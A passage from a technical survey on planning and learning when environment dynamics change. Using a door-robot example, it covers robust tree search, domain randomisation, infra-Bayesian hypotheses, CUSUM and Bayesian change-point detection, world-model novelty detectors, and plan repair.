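The table assumes that a success rate of 0.14 is equally possible now and in ten minutes. If the door can only deteriorate gradually, this assumption is too pessimistic for the next few steps and perhaps too optimistic for next year. With Lecarpentier and Rachelson's speed limit $L_p$, the planner's set of possible transition functions starts with only today's function and widens with time.

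Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS), looks ahead much as a chess program does:

1. From the current state, it builds a tree of possible actions and outcomes down to a fixed depth.
2. At each of the agent's decisions, it takes the action with the highest value.
3. At each outcome $k$ steps ahead, it takes the worst transition probabilities within a Wasserstein distance of $L_pk$ from today's. It also lowers the reward as far as a similar limit allows.
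4. The agent carries out the best first action, receives the new current transition function and starts again.

In the worst case in the third step, the adversary moves as much probability as the limit permits from the predicted outcomes to the worst one. The success rate at the door $k$ steps from now is therefore $0.9-L_pk$, until it reaches zero. With a limit of 0.1 per step, the rate is 0.6 when the robot arrives, and the door route takes at most 7.7 steps on average if the robot turns round at the right moment. With a limit of 0.2, the rate is 0.3 on arrival and falls to zero two tries later, so the worst case is about 15 steps and the robot takes the detour.

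The search checks each future step separately, requiring only that it be close enough to today. The adversary could therefore improve the door at one step and ruin it at the next, faster than the speed limit allows. Lecarpentier and Rachelson accept this inconsistency because enforcing the limit between successive steps would make the search much harder. As with the padlocks, any resulting error makes the plan more cautious.

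One test of RATS used a grid with two goals, one to the left and a closer one to the right, with holes beside the paths. Falling into a hole ends the run with a reward of −1. At first every move works as intended, but moves on one or both sides of the grid become increasingly slippery, until the agent has a 0.45 probability of slipping to each side. An ordinary planner, which assumes the current model is permanent, always heads right. RATS always heads left, where the path is less dangerous if it becomes slippery.

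RATS did better than the ordinary planner when only the right side became slippery, but its caution made it do worse when only the left did. Its returns varied less across these cases, and it had the best average over the worst 5% of runs. On that measure it beat even a planner that knew the whole future, because that planner maximised its average return over all runs.

The amount of computation grows quickly with search depth. A search of depth $d$ can have up to $(SA)^d$ end points, which is about $10^{14}$ at depth six for a maze with 54 cells and four moves. A shallower search relies more on estimates of the value beyond its last step. At $\gamma=0.9$ and depth six, 53% of an error in those estimates still reaches the root.

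### Training in many simulated worlds

A large robot cannot search such a tree, and its designer may not be able to write down an ambiguity set either. Domain randomisation replaces both with practice. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as friction, mass, motor strength and sensor delay, and a single policy has to cope with all of them. If $\nu$ is the distribution of the simulator's settings $\xi$, training maximises

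$$\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[V^{\pi}_{P_\xi}(s_0)\big],$$

an average where robust planning has a minimum. A condition that seldom occurs in training therefore has little influence on the policy, however badly it ends.

Suppose the door is locked in 5% of training episodes and opens with probability 0.9 in the rest. A policy with memory can learn to treat a run of failures as evidence that the door is locked, and the best such policy turns round after three. It reaches the desk after 21 steps on a locked day and loses almost no time on a normal one. If the designer instead varies the success rate between 0.5 and 0.9, the next try always has at least an even chance, so the best policy is to keep trying forever. The robot is then still helpless at a locked door, even though its training also randomised the door.

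Rapid motor adaptation, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues published in 2021 for a four-legged robot, makes the use of memory explicit. In simulation, a walking policy first learns with access to a compressed description of the true friction, load and other settings. A second network then learns to estimate this description from the robot's recent states and actions. On the real robot, where the true settings are unknown, the policy uses this estimate, which is updated several times a second. The policy doesn't have to be retrained, because it has already learned what to do for each description.

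The method can work somewhat outside its training range. Kumar and colleagues trained their robot in a simulator without stairs, yet it walked down a flight of them on a hiking trail in 70% of trials. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube, using ranges that widened as the policy improved. The hand could still make most moves with a rubber glove on or two fingers tied together, though neither condition had occurred in training.

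Such successes probably depend on the new condition calling for a familiar response. A step down disturbs a leg much as rough ground does, so a controller that compensates for one can often compensate for the other without identifying the cause. A locked door, however, calls for a different route, and a robot that was never rewarded in training for turning round at the door has not learned a response that the estimate could trigger. These demonstrations are therefore decent evidence about wear, load and terrain, but weak evidence about changes that alter which plan is possible.

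### Infra-Bayesianism: hypotheses that leave things open

Each simulator setting describes a complete world, and the real world may match none of them. A Bayesian learner has the same problem, since its usual guarantees assume that the true environment is one of its hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, weakens this requirement by allowing a hypothesis to describe only part of the world.

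"The detour always takes 12 steps" is such a hypothesis. It doesn't specify what the door does or whether the caretaker follows a rota. Formally, it is the set of all environments in which the detour takes 12 steps. The agent never needs an exact description of the true environment, as long as one of its hypotheses includes that environment.

In the simplest case, a hypothesis $H$ is a closed convex set of probability distributions over what may happen, also called a credal set. The agent values a payoff $f$ by its lower expectation,

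$$\mathbb E_H(f)=\min_{\mu\in H}\mathbb E_\mu(f),$$

and chooses the policy that makes this as high as possible. So far this is robust planning in other notation. The difference lies in how the agent learns from an observation. The obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, can make an agent abandon a good plan.

Suppose the robot has time to try only one of two doors. On a third of days, only the left door is open. On the others, the caretaker leaves either the right door or both doors open, and nobody knows how he decides. A lamp lights up when both are open. Before looking at the lamp, the robot can guarantee success on two thirds of days by planning to try the right door, compared with one third for the left.

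Now the lamp is dark. If the caretaker never opens both doors, the chance that the left one is open is 1/3. If he always opens both on his days, a dark lamp means that the left door must be the open one. The robot applies Bayes' rule to each possibility and finds that the left door has a guaranteed chance of 1/3 and the right door has a guaranteed chance of 0, so it switches to the left. A robot that does this every day cuts its overall guarantee from 2/3 to 1/3.

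Kosoy and Appel avoid the reversal by keeping track of what happens in the cases that the observation has ruled out. Their general hypothesis, an infradistribution, is a set of pairs $(m,b)$, subject to some closure conditions, with

$$\mathbb E_H(f)=\min_{(m,b)\in H}\big(m(f)+b\big).$$

Here $m$ is a measure whose total may be less than 1, and $b\ge0$ is the payoff already secured in the other cases. When the lamp is dark, $b=2/3-q$, where $q$ is the original probability that only the right door is open. This $b$ is the probability that both doors would have been open and the robot would have succeeded anyway. Trying the right door is worth $q+(2/3-q)=2/3$ whatever $q$ is, while trying the left is worth $1/3+(2/3-q)$, which can be as low as 1/3, so the robot keeps to its plan. A final rescaling completes the update without changing the ranking of actions.

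One of the theory's basic theorems is that updating in this way never reverses the original plan. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy also proved regret bounds for learning on slot machines whose payoffs follow credal sets, and in 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the approach to reinforcement learning with small numbers of states. The 2025 bounds don't account for the computing time an agent would need, so they show that learning is possible but don't provide a practical planner.

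The regret is also measured against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is as low a standard as the minimax value. If builders close the detour, the hypothesis that it always takes 12 steps becomes false, and its guarantee no longer holds. The agent could always keep the hypothesis that anything may happen, since no event can refute it, but that hypothesis guarantees nothing better than the worst possible outcome.

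### The event has to be in the set

All these methods protect the agent only against changes that the set, the simulator or the hypotheses contain. A designer who thinks of the lock can add it, but could also have given the robot a second version of the door from the start.

Widening the uncertainty set until any state may follow any action doesn't solve the problem, because the worst next state is then the same for every action. The future term in the worst-case Bellman equation no longer affects the comparison between actions, so the planner picks whichever gives the best immediate reward. If a robot loses one point per step wherever it goes, all its actions tie, and with a small added penalty for battery use, its best policy is to stand still.

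A natural reply is to use data to decide how wide the set should be. If the true transition function lies in the set, the policy's real value cannot be below its worst case over the set, a guarantee that Grand-Clément sets as an exercise. A set that contains the true function with probability 95% therefore gives a lower bound that holds with probability at least 95%.

This method assumes that the true probabilities stay the same. After 900 successes in 1,000 tries, a 95% interval for the probability that the door opens runs from 0.88 to 0.92. Further tries narrow the interval, so the robot excludes a locked door more firmly with every normal day. An interval built this way protects against having too little data, but not against a change in the door.

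Iten and colleagues account for drift by adding a term to the margin. The term sums the changes since the oldest retained episode and multiplies them by a coefficient that grows with the number of episodes retained, so more data can mean a wider margin. Suppose the robot tries the door ten times a week and the hinge may lose 0.01 a week. With the last seven weeks of data, sampling error adds about 0.07 to the margin and ageing adds 0.035, or roughly 0.11 in total. With a full year of data, the total is 0.29. Seven weeks gives about the smallest margin possible, so the robot's set will never become much narrower than that. Even the wider margin leaves the lowest plausible success rate far above 1/7.

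A set built from data can include the lock only if somebody has recorded locked days, in this building or in similar ones. Even after 300 trips without a lock, a chance of about 1% per trip is still compatible with the evidence at the 95% level.

That 1% suggests another reply, often called soft robustness, which is to weight the bad cases instead of assuming the worst one. With a 1% chance of a lock, the robot that tries five times needs 6.28 steps on average, and the detour isn't worth considering. A designer who wants more caution than a plain average can use a measure of risk. Ding, Jin and Lavaei (2022), in *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study one in changing environments, the entropic risk measure,

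$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\Big[\exp\Big(\beta\sum_t r_t\Big)\Big].$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. The further $\beta$ falls below zero, the more heavily long trips count. With the 1% lock in its model, the robot goes to the door and tries it at most three times if $\beta$ is between about −0.5 and zero. For lower values, it takes the detour. The designer can therefore adjust the robot's caution gradually, whereas the robust planner's caution was either on or off.

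Adjusting $\beta$ works because the model includes the lock. If the model left the lock out, the robot would prefer the door until $\beta$ reached about −2.3, since the only long trips it could foresee would be runs of ordinary failures. Even a very cautious robot would then walk to the locked door and stay there. This kind of caution also slows learning. The regret bounds of Ding and colleagues contain a factor of $e^{|\beta|H}$ for episodes of $H$ steps, which is about 36,000 for $\beta=-0.5$ and 21 steps, and their lower bound shows that some exponential factor is unavoidable.

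The strongest reply for the door robot is to reserve the worst case for steps that cannot be undone. A set that is rectangular by state and action allows this because the designer can choose a different width for each action. A failed try at the door uses up only one step, so an ordinary probability with a small catch-all is enough. If the door latches behind the robot, the designer should use the full worst case, including a blocked corridor beyond the door. If that door has a window, and a clear view removes the blocked corridor from the set, the planner will have the robot look through before it enters. Including the one step for looking, a normal trip takes 7.11 steps, compared with 12 for a planner that is equally cautious about every action.

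This takes much less work, and the designer doesn't have to guess what might block the corridor, only know that the robot couldn't come back. But that knowledge is also part of the model, and it can become outdated. If somebody replaces the handle on a door that has never latched, the door may start to latch, while the model still lists going through it as a step that can be undone.

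## Detecting that the transitions have changed

When somebody replaces the handle on a door, the robot's model stays the same, but the robot can still detect the change by comparing its predictions with what happens. A change detector makes this comparison and signals when the two disagree too much. It can signal when nothing has changed (a false alarm) or take a long time to signal after a real change (the detection delay). Reducing one usually increases the other.

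### Checking a plan as it runs

The oldest approach, which uses no statistics, is PLANEX, a program that Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) wrote to supervise the plans of a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. For each step of a plan, PLANEX has a list of the facts that must hold at that point for the rest of the plan to reach the goal. These are the preconditions of all remaining steps, except those that the plan itself will bring about. Fikes and colleagues store these facts in a triangular table and call each list a kernel.

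In their example, a robot in room 1 has to fetch a box from room 2. It plans to go through the door and then push the box back through it, which gives three kernels:

| Kernel | Facts that must hold | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A door connects the robot's room to the box's room, and a door connects the box's room to room 1 | Sends the robot through the door |
| 2 | The robot and the box are in the same room, and a door connects it to room 1 | Has the robot push the box |
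| 3 | The box is in room 1 | Stops |

After every step, PLANEX checks the kernels from last to first and acts on the first true one it finds. If somebody has already brought the box to room 1, PLANEX stops at once. If the robot loses the box halfway through a push, kernel 2 is still true and the robot pushes again. If no kernel is true, PLANEX calls the planner for a new plan.

A plan can also remain valid after it stops being the best one. Suppose builders open a passage that shortens the detour from 12 steps to 5. The door still works, so every kernel holds and PLANEX continues with the longer route. *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) extends the check to such cases. Its planner ranks partial plans by their cost so far plus an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost. When the search ends, the planner has a list of alternatives that looked worse or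 were impossible. The program attaches these alternatives to each step of the chosen plan, with formulas that give their cost and feasibility in terms of the facts at that step.

When an observation differs from the prediction, the program recalculates only the formulas that mention the changed facts. Suppose a shopper plans to buy goods at a nearby but expensive market. If a price changes at a market that none of the formulas mention, the program recalculates nothing. If the order doubles, it recalculates the cost of shopping at each market, because a longer drive to a cheaper one may now be worthwhile. It requests a new plan if an alternative has become both possible and cheaper.

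Fritz and McIlraith tested this on 2,574 artificial disturbances of a shopping problem. On average, the check was 209 times faster than replanning from scratch. It confirmed the current plan as optimal in 1,785 cases and found it invalid in 105. In the other 684, it triggered replanning because an alternative looked better, but in 340 of them the planner produced the same plan again. The check never wrongly approves a plan, but to stay fast it sometimes triggers unnecessary replanning.

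That guarantee assumes that the program has correct information about the current situation and that its descriptions of the actions are still correct. It therefore covers a changed price but not an action whose effects have changed. *Monitoring Policy Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) addresses the same problem for policies in MDPs, where exogenous events or an incorrect model can lead the agent into a state that the planner did not account for.

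PLANEX can also fail to detect such a change. Fikes and colleagues describe a robot that finds a door locked and reaches its target through another room, reusing part of its original plan. This works only if the robot's description of the world reflects the lock, for example because the fact that the door connects the two rooms has been removed. The door robot's description has no such fact to remove. After a failed try, the robot is still at the door and the same kernel is still true, so PLANEX would have it try again forever.

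The monitor should check each action's expected effects as well as its preconditions. For example, after the robot tries to go through a door, the monitor should check that it is on the other side. If the action were supposed to work every time, one missing effect would prove that something was wrong. If it normally fails one time in ten, a single failure is weak evidence, and the robot needs to combine it with the results of later tries.

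### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The standard method for this is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It requires two probabilities for each possible observation $x$: $p_0(x)$ before the change and $p_1(x)$ after it. The log-likelihood ratio

$$\ell_i=\log\frac{p_1(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}$$

is positive if observation $i$ is more likely after the change and negative if it is less likely.

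If the change happened just before observation $k$, the evidence for it is the sum of the ratios from $k$ onwards. Nobody knows $k$, so CUSUM uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative:

$$S_n=\max\Big(0,\ \max_{k\le n}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\ell_i\Big).$$

The detector doesn't need to store old observations. The best starting point is either the same as one step earlier or a fresh start, which gives the rule

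$$S_n=\max(0,\ S_{n-1}+\ell_n).$$

It signals a change when $S_n$ reaches a threshold.

Suppose a try at the door succeeds with probability 0.9 normally and 0.1 if the door is jammed. A failure adds $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.2$ to the sum and a success subtracts 2.2, but the sum never falls below zero. The detector therefore counts net failures. A threshold of 6.6 corresponds to three net failures, such as three failures in a row, or two failures, a success and two more failures.

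To find how often a normal door causes a false alarm, let $e_k$ be the average number of tries it takes for the count to rise from $k$ to $k+1$. From zero, the robot waits for one failure, so $e_0=10$. From any higher count, nine tries in ten lower the count to $k-1$, and it must then climb back to $k$ and on to $k+1$, so $e_k=1+0.9\,(e_{k-1}+e_k)$, or $e_k=10+9e_{k-1}$. The first three values are 10, 100 and 910, which add up to 1,020, so a threshold of three gives a false alarm about every 1,020 tries. The same calculation with the probabilities reversed gives the delay on a jammed door.

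| Threshold, in net failures | Average tries between false alarms | Average delay on a jammed door, in tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1,020 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 9,220 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 83,030 | 6.1 |

Each increase in the threshold makes false alarms about nine times rarer but adds about 1.25 tries to the delay. Gary Lorden and George Moustakides later proved that no detector with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay, provided both probabilities are known and the observations are independent.

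The designer can use these numbers to choose a threshold. Suppose a false alarm sends the robot on one unnecessary detour of about 12 steps. Raising the threshold from three to four then saves 0.0115 steps per trip on average but adds 1.25 steps each time the door jams. The higher threshold is worthwhile if the door jams less often than about once in 110 trips. If a false alarm makes the robot stop using the door permanently, it wastes far more steps, and the threshold should be higher.

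A milder change takes much longer to detect. To watch for a drop from 0.9 to 0.8, the designer would add 0.69 for each failure and subtract 0.12 for each success. At about the same false alarm rate as before, this detector needs roughly 60 tries to signal, because a door that opens 80% of the time produces mostly the same results as one that opens 90%.

### Keeping a probability for every possible change date

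CUSUM needs to know what the door will be like after the change. Bayesian online change-point detection doesn't. Ryan Adams and David MacKay published a version of it in 2007, as did Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu. The method keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. After each new observation, it does the following:

1. For each run length, it works out how likely the new observation was, using only the data since the supposed change.
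2. It multiplies the probability of that run length by this likelihood.
3. It moves a small share $H$ of the result to run length zero, in case a change has just happened, and the rest to a run length one longer.
4. It rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The share $H$, called the hazard, is the probability of a change at each step. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000 for the door, and the robot considers every success rate equally likely after a change. A changed door then produces $n$ failures in a row with probability $1/(n+1)$, while a normal door does so with probability $0.1^n$. Leaving aside changes at other moments, the odds that the door changed just before the failures began are

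$$\frac{0.001\times10^{n}}{n+1}.$$

The probability of a change is 20% after three failures, 67% after four and 94% after five. A CUSUM detector with a threshold of three would already have signalled a change, partly because its designer specified what kind of change it should detect.

The Bayesian method takes more computation than CUSUM, which stores a single number. After 10,000 tries the Bayesian method has 10,000 run lengths to update, although a program can drop the very unlikely ones. If the designer knows the likely fault and the robot will respond in the same way every time, there is little reason to use anything more complicated than CUSUM.

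The extra work is worthwhile when the robot needs more than an alarm. The robot can weigh the probability of a change against the drawbacks of another try, and use the run length to decide how much old data to keep when it updates its model. The hazard can also vary with the time of day, for example rising at six when the caretaker makes his rounds. The method doesn't require guessing the door's new success rate, but it still depends on a sensible hazard and a correct description of ordinary failures.

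The same method can monitor an agent's overall performance. Shmakov, Rajak and colleagues (2024) use a Bayesian detector for this in *Bayesian Online Non-Stationary Detection for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Because rewards may be missing or late, they also propose a substitute calculated from states and actions alone. They report that the detector found a range of changes in simulated control tasks more effectively than the comparison tests.

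### Surprise in a learned world model

A robot with a camera receives thousands of numbers at each step. Nobody can write down their probabilities by hand, but a world model can learn to predict the numbers. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector built around DreamerV2, the program that failed the LoCA tests.

At each step, DreamerV2 forms two estimates of the current situation $z$. The first, $p(z\mid h)$, uses only the history $h$ of earlier observations and actions. The second, $p(z\mid h,x)$, also uses the new image $x$. The detector measures surprise as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the first to the second,

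$$KL\big[p(z\mid h,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid h)\big]=\sum_z p(z\mid h,x)\log\frac{p(z\mid h,x)}{p(z\mid h)}.$$

The surprise is zero if the image leaves the prediction unchanged, and it grows the more the image contradicts the prediction. If the image makes it certain whether the door opened, the surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the probability predicted for that outcome. With a predicted success rate of 0.9, the surprise is 0.11 for a success and 2.30 for a failure.

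The difficulty is deciding how much surprise is too much. A fixed threshold requires some idea of how large the changes will be, which a designer doesn't have for unforeseen ones. Zollicoffer and colleagues calculate a new threshold from the model at every step. They treat an observation as normal if

$$KL\big[p(z\mid h,x)\|p(z\mid h)\big]\le KL\big[p(z\mid h,x)\|p(z\mid h_0)\big]-KL\big[p(z\mid h,x)\|p(z\mid h_0,x)\big],$$

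where $h_0$ is an empty history. The first term on the right measures the error of a guess made with neither history nor image. The second measures the error of a guess made from the image alone. Their difference is therefore the amount by which the image improves on a blank guess.

Suppose the blank guess has an error of 3 and the image-only guess an error of 0.5, so the threshold is the difference, 2.5. If the history predicts the image well, the surprise might be 0.1, and the detector doesn't signal. After a change, the history becomes misleading, and the surprise might rise to 4, which triggers the detector. An unfamiliar image is also harder to interpret without its history, which raises the image-only error and so lowers the threshold. If the threshold becomes negative, the detector always signals, because the surprise is a KL divergence and can't be negative.

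The experiments covered a small gridworld with a key and a door, four Atari games and four simulated bodies. In each case, an agent first learned the normal environment. The experimenters then ran its fixed policy for 300 episodes in each changed version. They compared the detector with two others whose thresholds they had tuned by hand:

- PP-Mare compares the image that the world model predicts with the one it reconstructs after seeing the real image.
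- RIQN, an earlier method, has five networks predict each feature of the next observation and runs a separate CUSUM on each feature's error.

The table gives the average delay in steps, followed by the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a changed observation receives a higher score than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Change | World-model threshold | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
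| Gridworld: flipped actions | under 0.01; 0.99 | 0.1; 0.96 | 2.3; 0.89 |
| Freeway: invisible cars | under 0.01; at least 0.99 | 2.3; at least 0.99 | 2.9; 0.94 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 52.6; 0.71 | 22.5; 0.61 | 347.5; 0.51 |
| Walker: high friction | 5.9; at least 0.99 | 2.0; 0.96 | 13.6; 0.72 |
| Cartpole: low damping | 20.2; 0.78 | 110.8; 0.40 | 5.3; 0.54 |
| Quadruped: low damping | 89.8; 0.51 | 49.1; 0.45 | 94.3; 0.43 |

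In unchanged environments, the world-model detector had a false-positive rate of at most 1%. RIQN averaged 28% on the simulated bodies and 31% on the Atari games, and reached 68% on Cartpole, so its short delay on Cartpole is little evidence that it detects changes well. Running one CUSUM per feature probably contributes to RIQN's high false-positive rates. If each of 100 independent detectors gives a false alarm every 1,020 steps, together they give one about every ten steps.

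These results are strong for changes that contradict something the model has learned with confidence, such as the effect of an action. Several of the Atari changes, such as differently coloured cars, were also visible in the image, so detecting them is weaker evidence that a method can detect changed transitions. The quadruped result is more worrying, because all three detectors scored close to chance or below even though a change in damping alters how the robot's body moves at every step.

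A test that judges one step at a time also has trouble with changed probabilities. If the door's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5, each result is still possible under the old model. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) describes a Monopoly-playing program that detects changed probabilities differently from changed rules and facts. The program stores the game's rules and fixed facts as a graph, so it can detect a property's new price from one observation. If the die is replaced with one that has fewer sides, each roll could still have come from the old die, so the program has to track the distribution of rolls until it is confident that the distribution has shifted.

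### Watching rewards or behaviour instead

Monitoring every transition can produce alarms about changes that don't affect performance, such as a new colour on the corridor walls. Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately ignore such changes by monitoring the reward instead and signalling only when the agent does worse.

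A learning agent's rewards change even in a stationary environment, because its policy changes. Canonaco and colleagues therefore compare two batches of experience as if a single common policy had produced both. They weight each trajectory by how much more or less likely the common policy would have been to choose its actions than the policy that produced it. The environment's transition probabilities cancel out of this weight, so the method needs no model. A statistical test then compares the two weighted averages, and a CUSUM combines the results of successive tests. The common policy has to be close to both of the policies the agent actually used. In a simple test with no change, the method gave false alarms 4.6% of the time with a well-chosen common policy and 17% with a poor one.

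Rewards are also noisy. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two cooperating agents for 40,000 episodes and changed the task halfway through. One agent saw the colour of a target and sent messages to the other, which had to move to the target. Three detectors received only the total reward of each episode, in three runs per type of change.

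| Detector | Delay after a changed reward rule, in episodes | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 18,424, in the one run that detected it | 0 |
| Smoothed rewards | 104 | 298 |
| Variability of smoothed rewards | 251 | 11 |

The smoothed detector had the shortest delay, 104 episodes, but this is no evidence that it detected the change. Before the change it gave 298 alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67. At that rate, its average delay would have been about 67 episodes even if it had ignored the change. The third detector gave an alarm only about every 1,900 episodes before the change, so its delay of 251 is more convincing, though it comes from only three runs. Some of the early alarms may also reflect the agents' own learning.

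A detector can also look for changes in what the agent does. In *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Liu, Lu and colleagues present BADA, which summarises each recent sequence of states, actions and rewards as a point in an abstract space. It measures the Wasserstein distance between the latest group of points and the previous one. To judge whether that distance is unusual, it repeatedly pools the two groups, splits them at random and measures the distance again. BADA signals a change if almost no random split gives a distance as large as the original distance.

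Liu and colleagues tested BADA in four scenarios of the shooting game Doom, changing the lighting, the textures, the number of enemies or the whole map. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if a detector finds every change and gives no false alarms. BADA scored between 0.78 and 0.95, while a detector based on rewards scored between 0.35 and 0.80. BADA's score fell when changes were more frequent, from 0.89 with two changes to 0.56 with nine, because the agent had less time to settle into stable behavior.

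BADA needs no hand-set distance threshold, but the designer still chooses a significance level. At the usual 5%, a stable agent triggers a false alarm about once in 20 tests. An agent that is still learning may trigger more, since its behaviour changes even when the environment doesn't.

For the door robot, the three kinds of detector would differ as follows:

| Change | Transitions | Rewards | Behaviour |
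|---|---|---|---|
| The caretaker locks the door | Signals after three or four tries | Signals after a few unusually long trips | Signals after a few trips with repeated tries |
| The success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.8 | Signals after roughly 60 tries | The average trip grows only from 6.11 to 6.25 steps | Slightly more tries per trip |
| A painter repaints the corridor | May signal if the robot uses a camera | No signal | No signal unless the policy reacts to colour |
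| Builders close the unused detour | No signal | No signal | No signal |

Transitions are the best thing to monitor here, because the robot can detect a locked door before it has lost much time. Rewards are a useful second check on whether a change matters. But ignoring a change because it hasn't yet affected the reward can be dangerous. The closed detour, for example, doesn't lower the reward until the robot needs it.

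### Trolleys, stiff hinges and wrong baselines

CUSUM's false-alarm figures assume that failures are independent, but they aren't when a trolley is blocking the door. Suppose that a trolley blocks the robot's first try and has a 20% chance of moving away before each later one. The robot will then fail three times in a row on about two-thirds of such occasions, and the detector will signal a lasting change when there was only one-off interference. Zollicoffer and colleagues define the changes they look for as permanent, but a test that can signal after a single step cannot determine how long the cause will last.

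Time between observations helps more than additional observations in quick succession. The robot could wait 20 steps for the trolley to move, but the detour takes only 15, so it is better to take the detour now and leave the diagnosis until the next trip. The robot can therefore keep two counts. It uses the number of tries on the current trip to decide when to turn round, and a second count, which includes only the first try of each trip, to decide when to change the model. With a threshold of three, the second count gives a false alarm about once every 1,020 trips and detects a jammed door after 3.6 trips on average. A trolley adds at most one failure per trip to this count, so it can't set off an alarm by itself unless it blocks the door on at least three trips.

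Drift can set off a detector designed for a jammed door. As the hinge stiffens, alarms become more frequent, coming about every 135 tries when the success rate has fallen to 0.8 and every 44 tries at 0.7. With ten tries a week, the first alarm would typically come after about three months. The door would still be the better route for more than a year, so treating it as jammed would be a mistake.

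The designer might try to prevent these alarms by recalculating the normal success rate from the last 100 tries. At ten tries a week, those tries are five weeks old on average, so the recalculated rate is only about 0.05 above the true one. With so small a difference, the detector may never signal, even as the success rate falls towards the 1/7 at which the robot should change routes. A second detector avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline from the day of installation. It can't identify when the drift began, but it can show how far the success rate has fallen since installation.

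A fixed baseline must be correct from the start. If the door has always opened only 70% of the time and the designer wrote 0.9, the detector gives an alarm every 44 tries even though nothing has changed. A faulty sensor can also cause false alarms, or it can hide a real change by reporting every try as a success. If the baseline comes from a learned world model, it is also unreliable wherever the agent has little experience.

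Zollicoffer and colleagues demonstrated this in a gridworld where they had disabled the goal. Their detector should have signalled when the agent interacted with the goal, but it was right only 49% of the time. It often raised a false alarm when the agent turned round and saw the back of an open door for the first time. In training, the agent had always walked from left to right and had never needed to look back. When they trained the agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 91%.

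Continued learning can also hide a change. A world model that trains on new data gradually learns to predict the locked door, and the surprise disappears. The robot should therefore record each alarm when it occurs, because low surprise a week later may only mean that the model has learned the change.

### Paying to look

None of these detectors can find a change in a place unless the robot goes there or gets information about it in some other way. DARLING sets aside some episodes for random actions, but a designer who knows the downsides of exploring can choose those actions more carefully.

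Boutilier, in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, works out when a check is worth its cost. If a precondition fails with probability $q$, the value of learning this in advance is

$$q\times\big(v_{\text{warned}}-v_{\text{surprised}}\big),$$

where the two values are those of the best plan with a warning and the best plan after running into the failure. A robot that tries a locked door five times needs 23 steps to reach the desk, and one that knows about the lock needs 12. The warning saves 11 steps. If the door is locked on 1% of days, asking the caretaker before each trip is worth only 0.11 steps. If yesterday's alarm has raised the probability to 50%, it is worth 5.5 steps. The robot should therefore check rarely when nothing seems wrong and be much more willing to check after an alarm.

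The value of checking a precondition also depends on when it is checked. Boutilier gives the example of a traffic jam on a road that a driver will reach in several hours. The jam may clear by then, so an early report is of little use if the driver can still choose another road later. A sensor may also be wrong, and an early check may make a later one unnecessary. Deciding what to check and when is a POMDP that grows exponentially with the number of preconditions. Solving it exactly for a three-step plan took 2.7 hours on a computer of the time. Solving each precondition separately and combining the results took about six seconds, and the decisions were within 5% of the best value on average. This method assumes that preconditions fail independently, so its estimates would be wrong if a fire alarm closed every door at once.

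The same reasoning gives a schedule for places the robot has stopped visiting. Suppose the door is locked and the robot takes the detour every day. Going to the door and trying it once costs 7 extra steps if it is still locked, since the trip then takes 19 steps instead of 12. If the caretaker has unlocked it, each trip by the detour wastes 5.89 steps. Let $u$ be the chance per trip that he unlocks it, and suppose that the robot checks every $m$ trips. Ignoring the occasional failed try at an unlocked door, the average total cost until the robot discovers the change is about

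$$\frac{7}{um}+\frac{5.89\,m}{2},$$

which is lowest at $m=\sqrt{2.38/u}$. If the caretaker unlocks the door after 100 trips on average, the robot should check about every 15 trips. If he takes 1,000 trips on average, it should check about every 49. The interval grows only with the square root, so even a change that seems unlikely deserves an occasional check.

The robot should check the detour while the door still works, because the detour is its only alternative. If there is a 1% chance each day that the detour closes for good, and the robot makes one trip a day, using the detour every tenth trip adds 0.59 steps to the average trip. The chance that the detour has closed undetected then never exceeds 10%, compared with 45% after 60 days without a visit. But if the door latches behind the robot, or the detour has a step that can't be undone, a visit is a dangerous way to check the route.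 A camera in the corridor or a message from the builders would be safer, even if it took more effort than the extra steps.

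## Replanning and relearning after a change

The robot's detector has signalled that the door no longer opens. The robot still has to reach the desk on this trip, and its designer has to decide how it should treat the door on later trips. With an explicit plan, the robot can search for another route at once, but with a learned policy it first has to collect new data, which can take thousands of trips.

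### Repairing a plan or starting again

After a surprise, a planner can replan by discarding its plan and searching again from the current state, or it can repair the plan by replacing only the steps that no longer work. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared the two in *Plan Stability*. Their repair program starts from the old plan and looks for faults, such as an action whose preconditions no longer hold, then adds and removes actions until no faults remain. They measured how much a plan had changed by counting the actions that appear in only one of the two versions. Repair kept more of the original plan than replanning and could also be faster.

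Stability matters when people have made arrangements around a plan. Suppose the robot has to deliver parcels to ten rooms and finds one of them locked. A repair might move that room to the end of the round and keep the others in the same order. A new plan might be four steps shorter but reach most rooms at unexpected times, when nobody is there to take the parcel.

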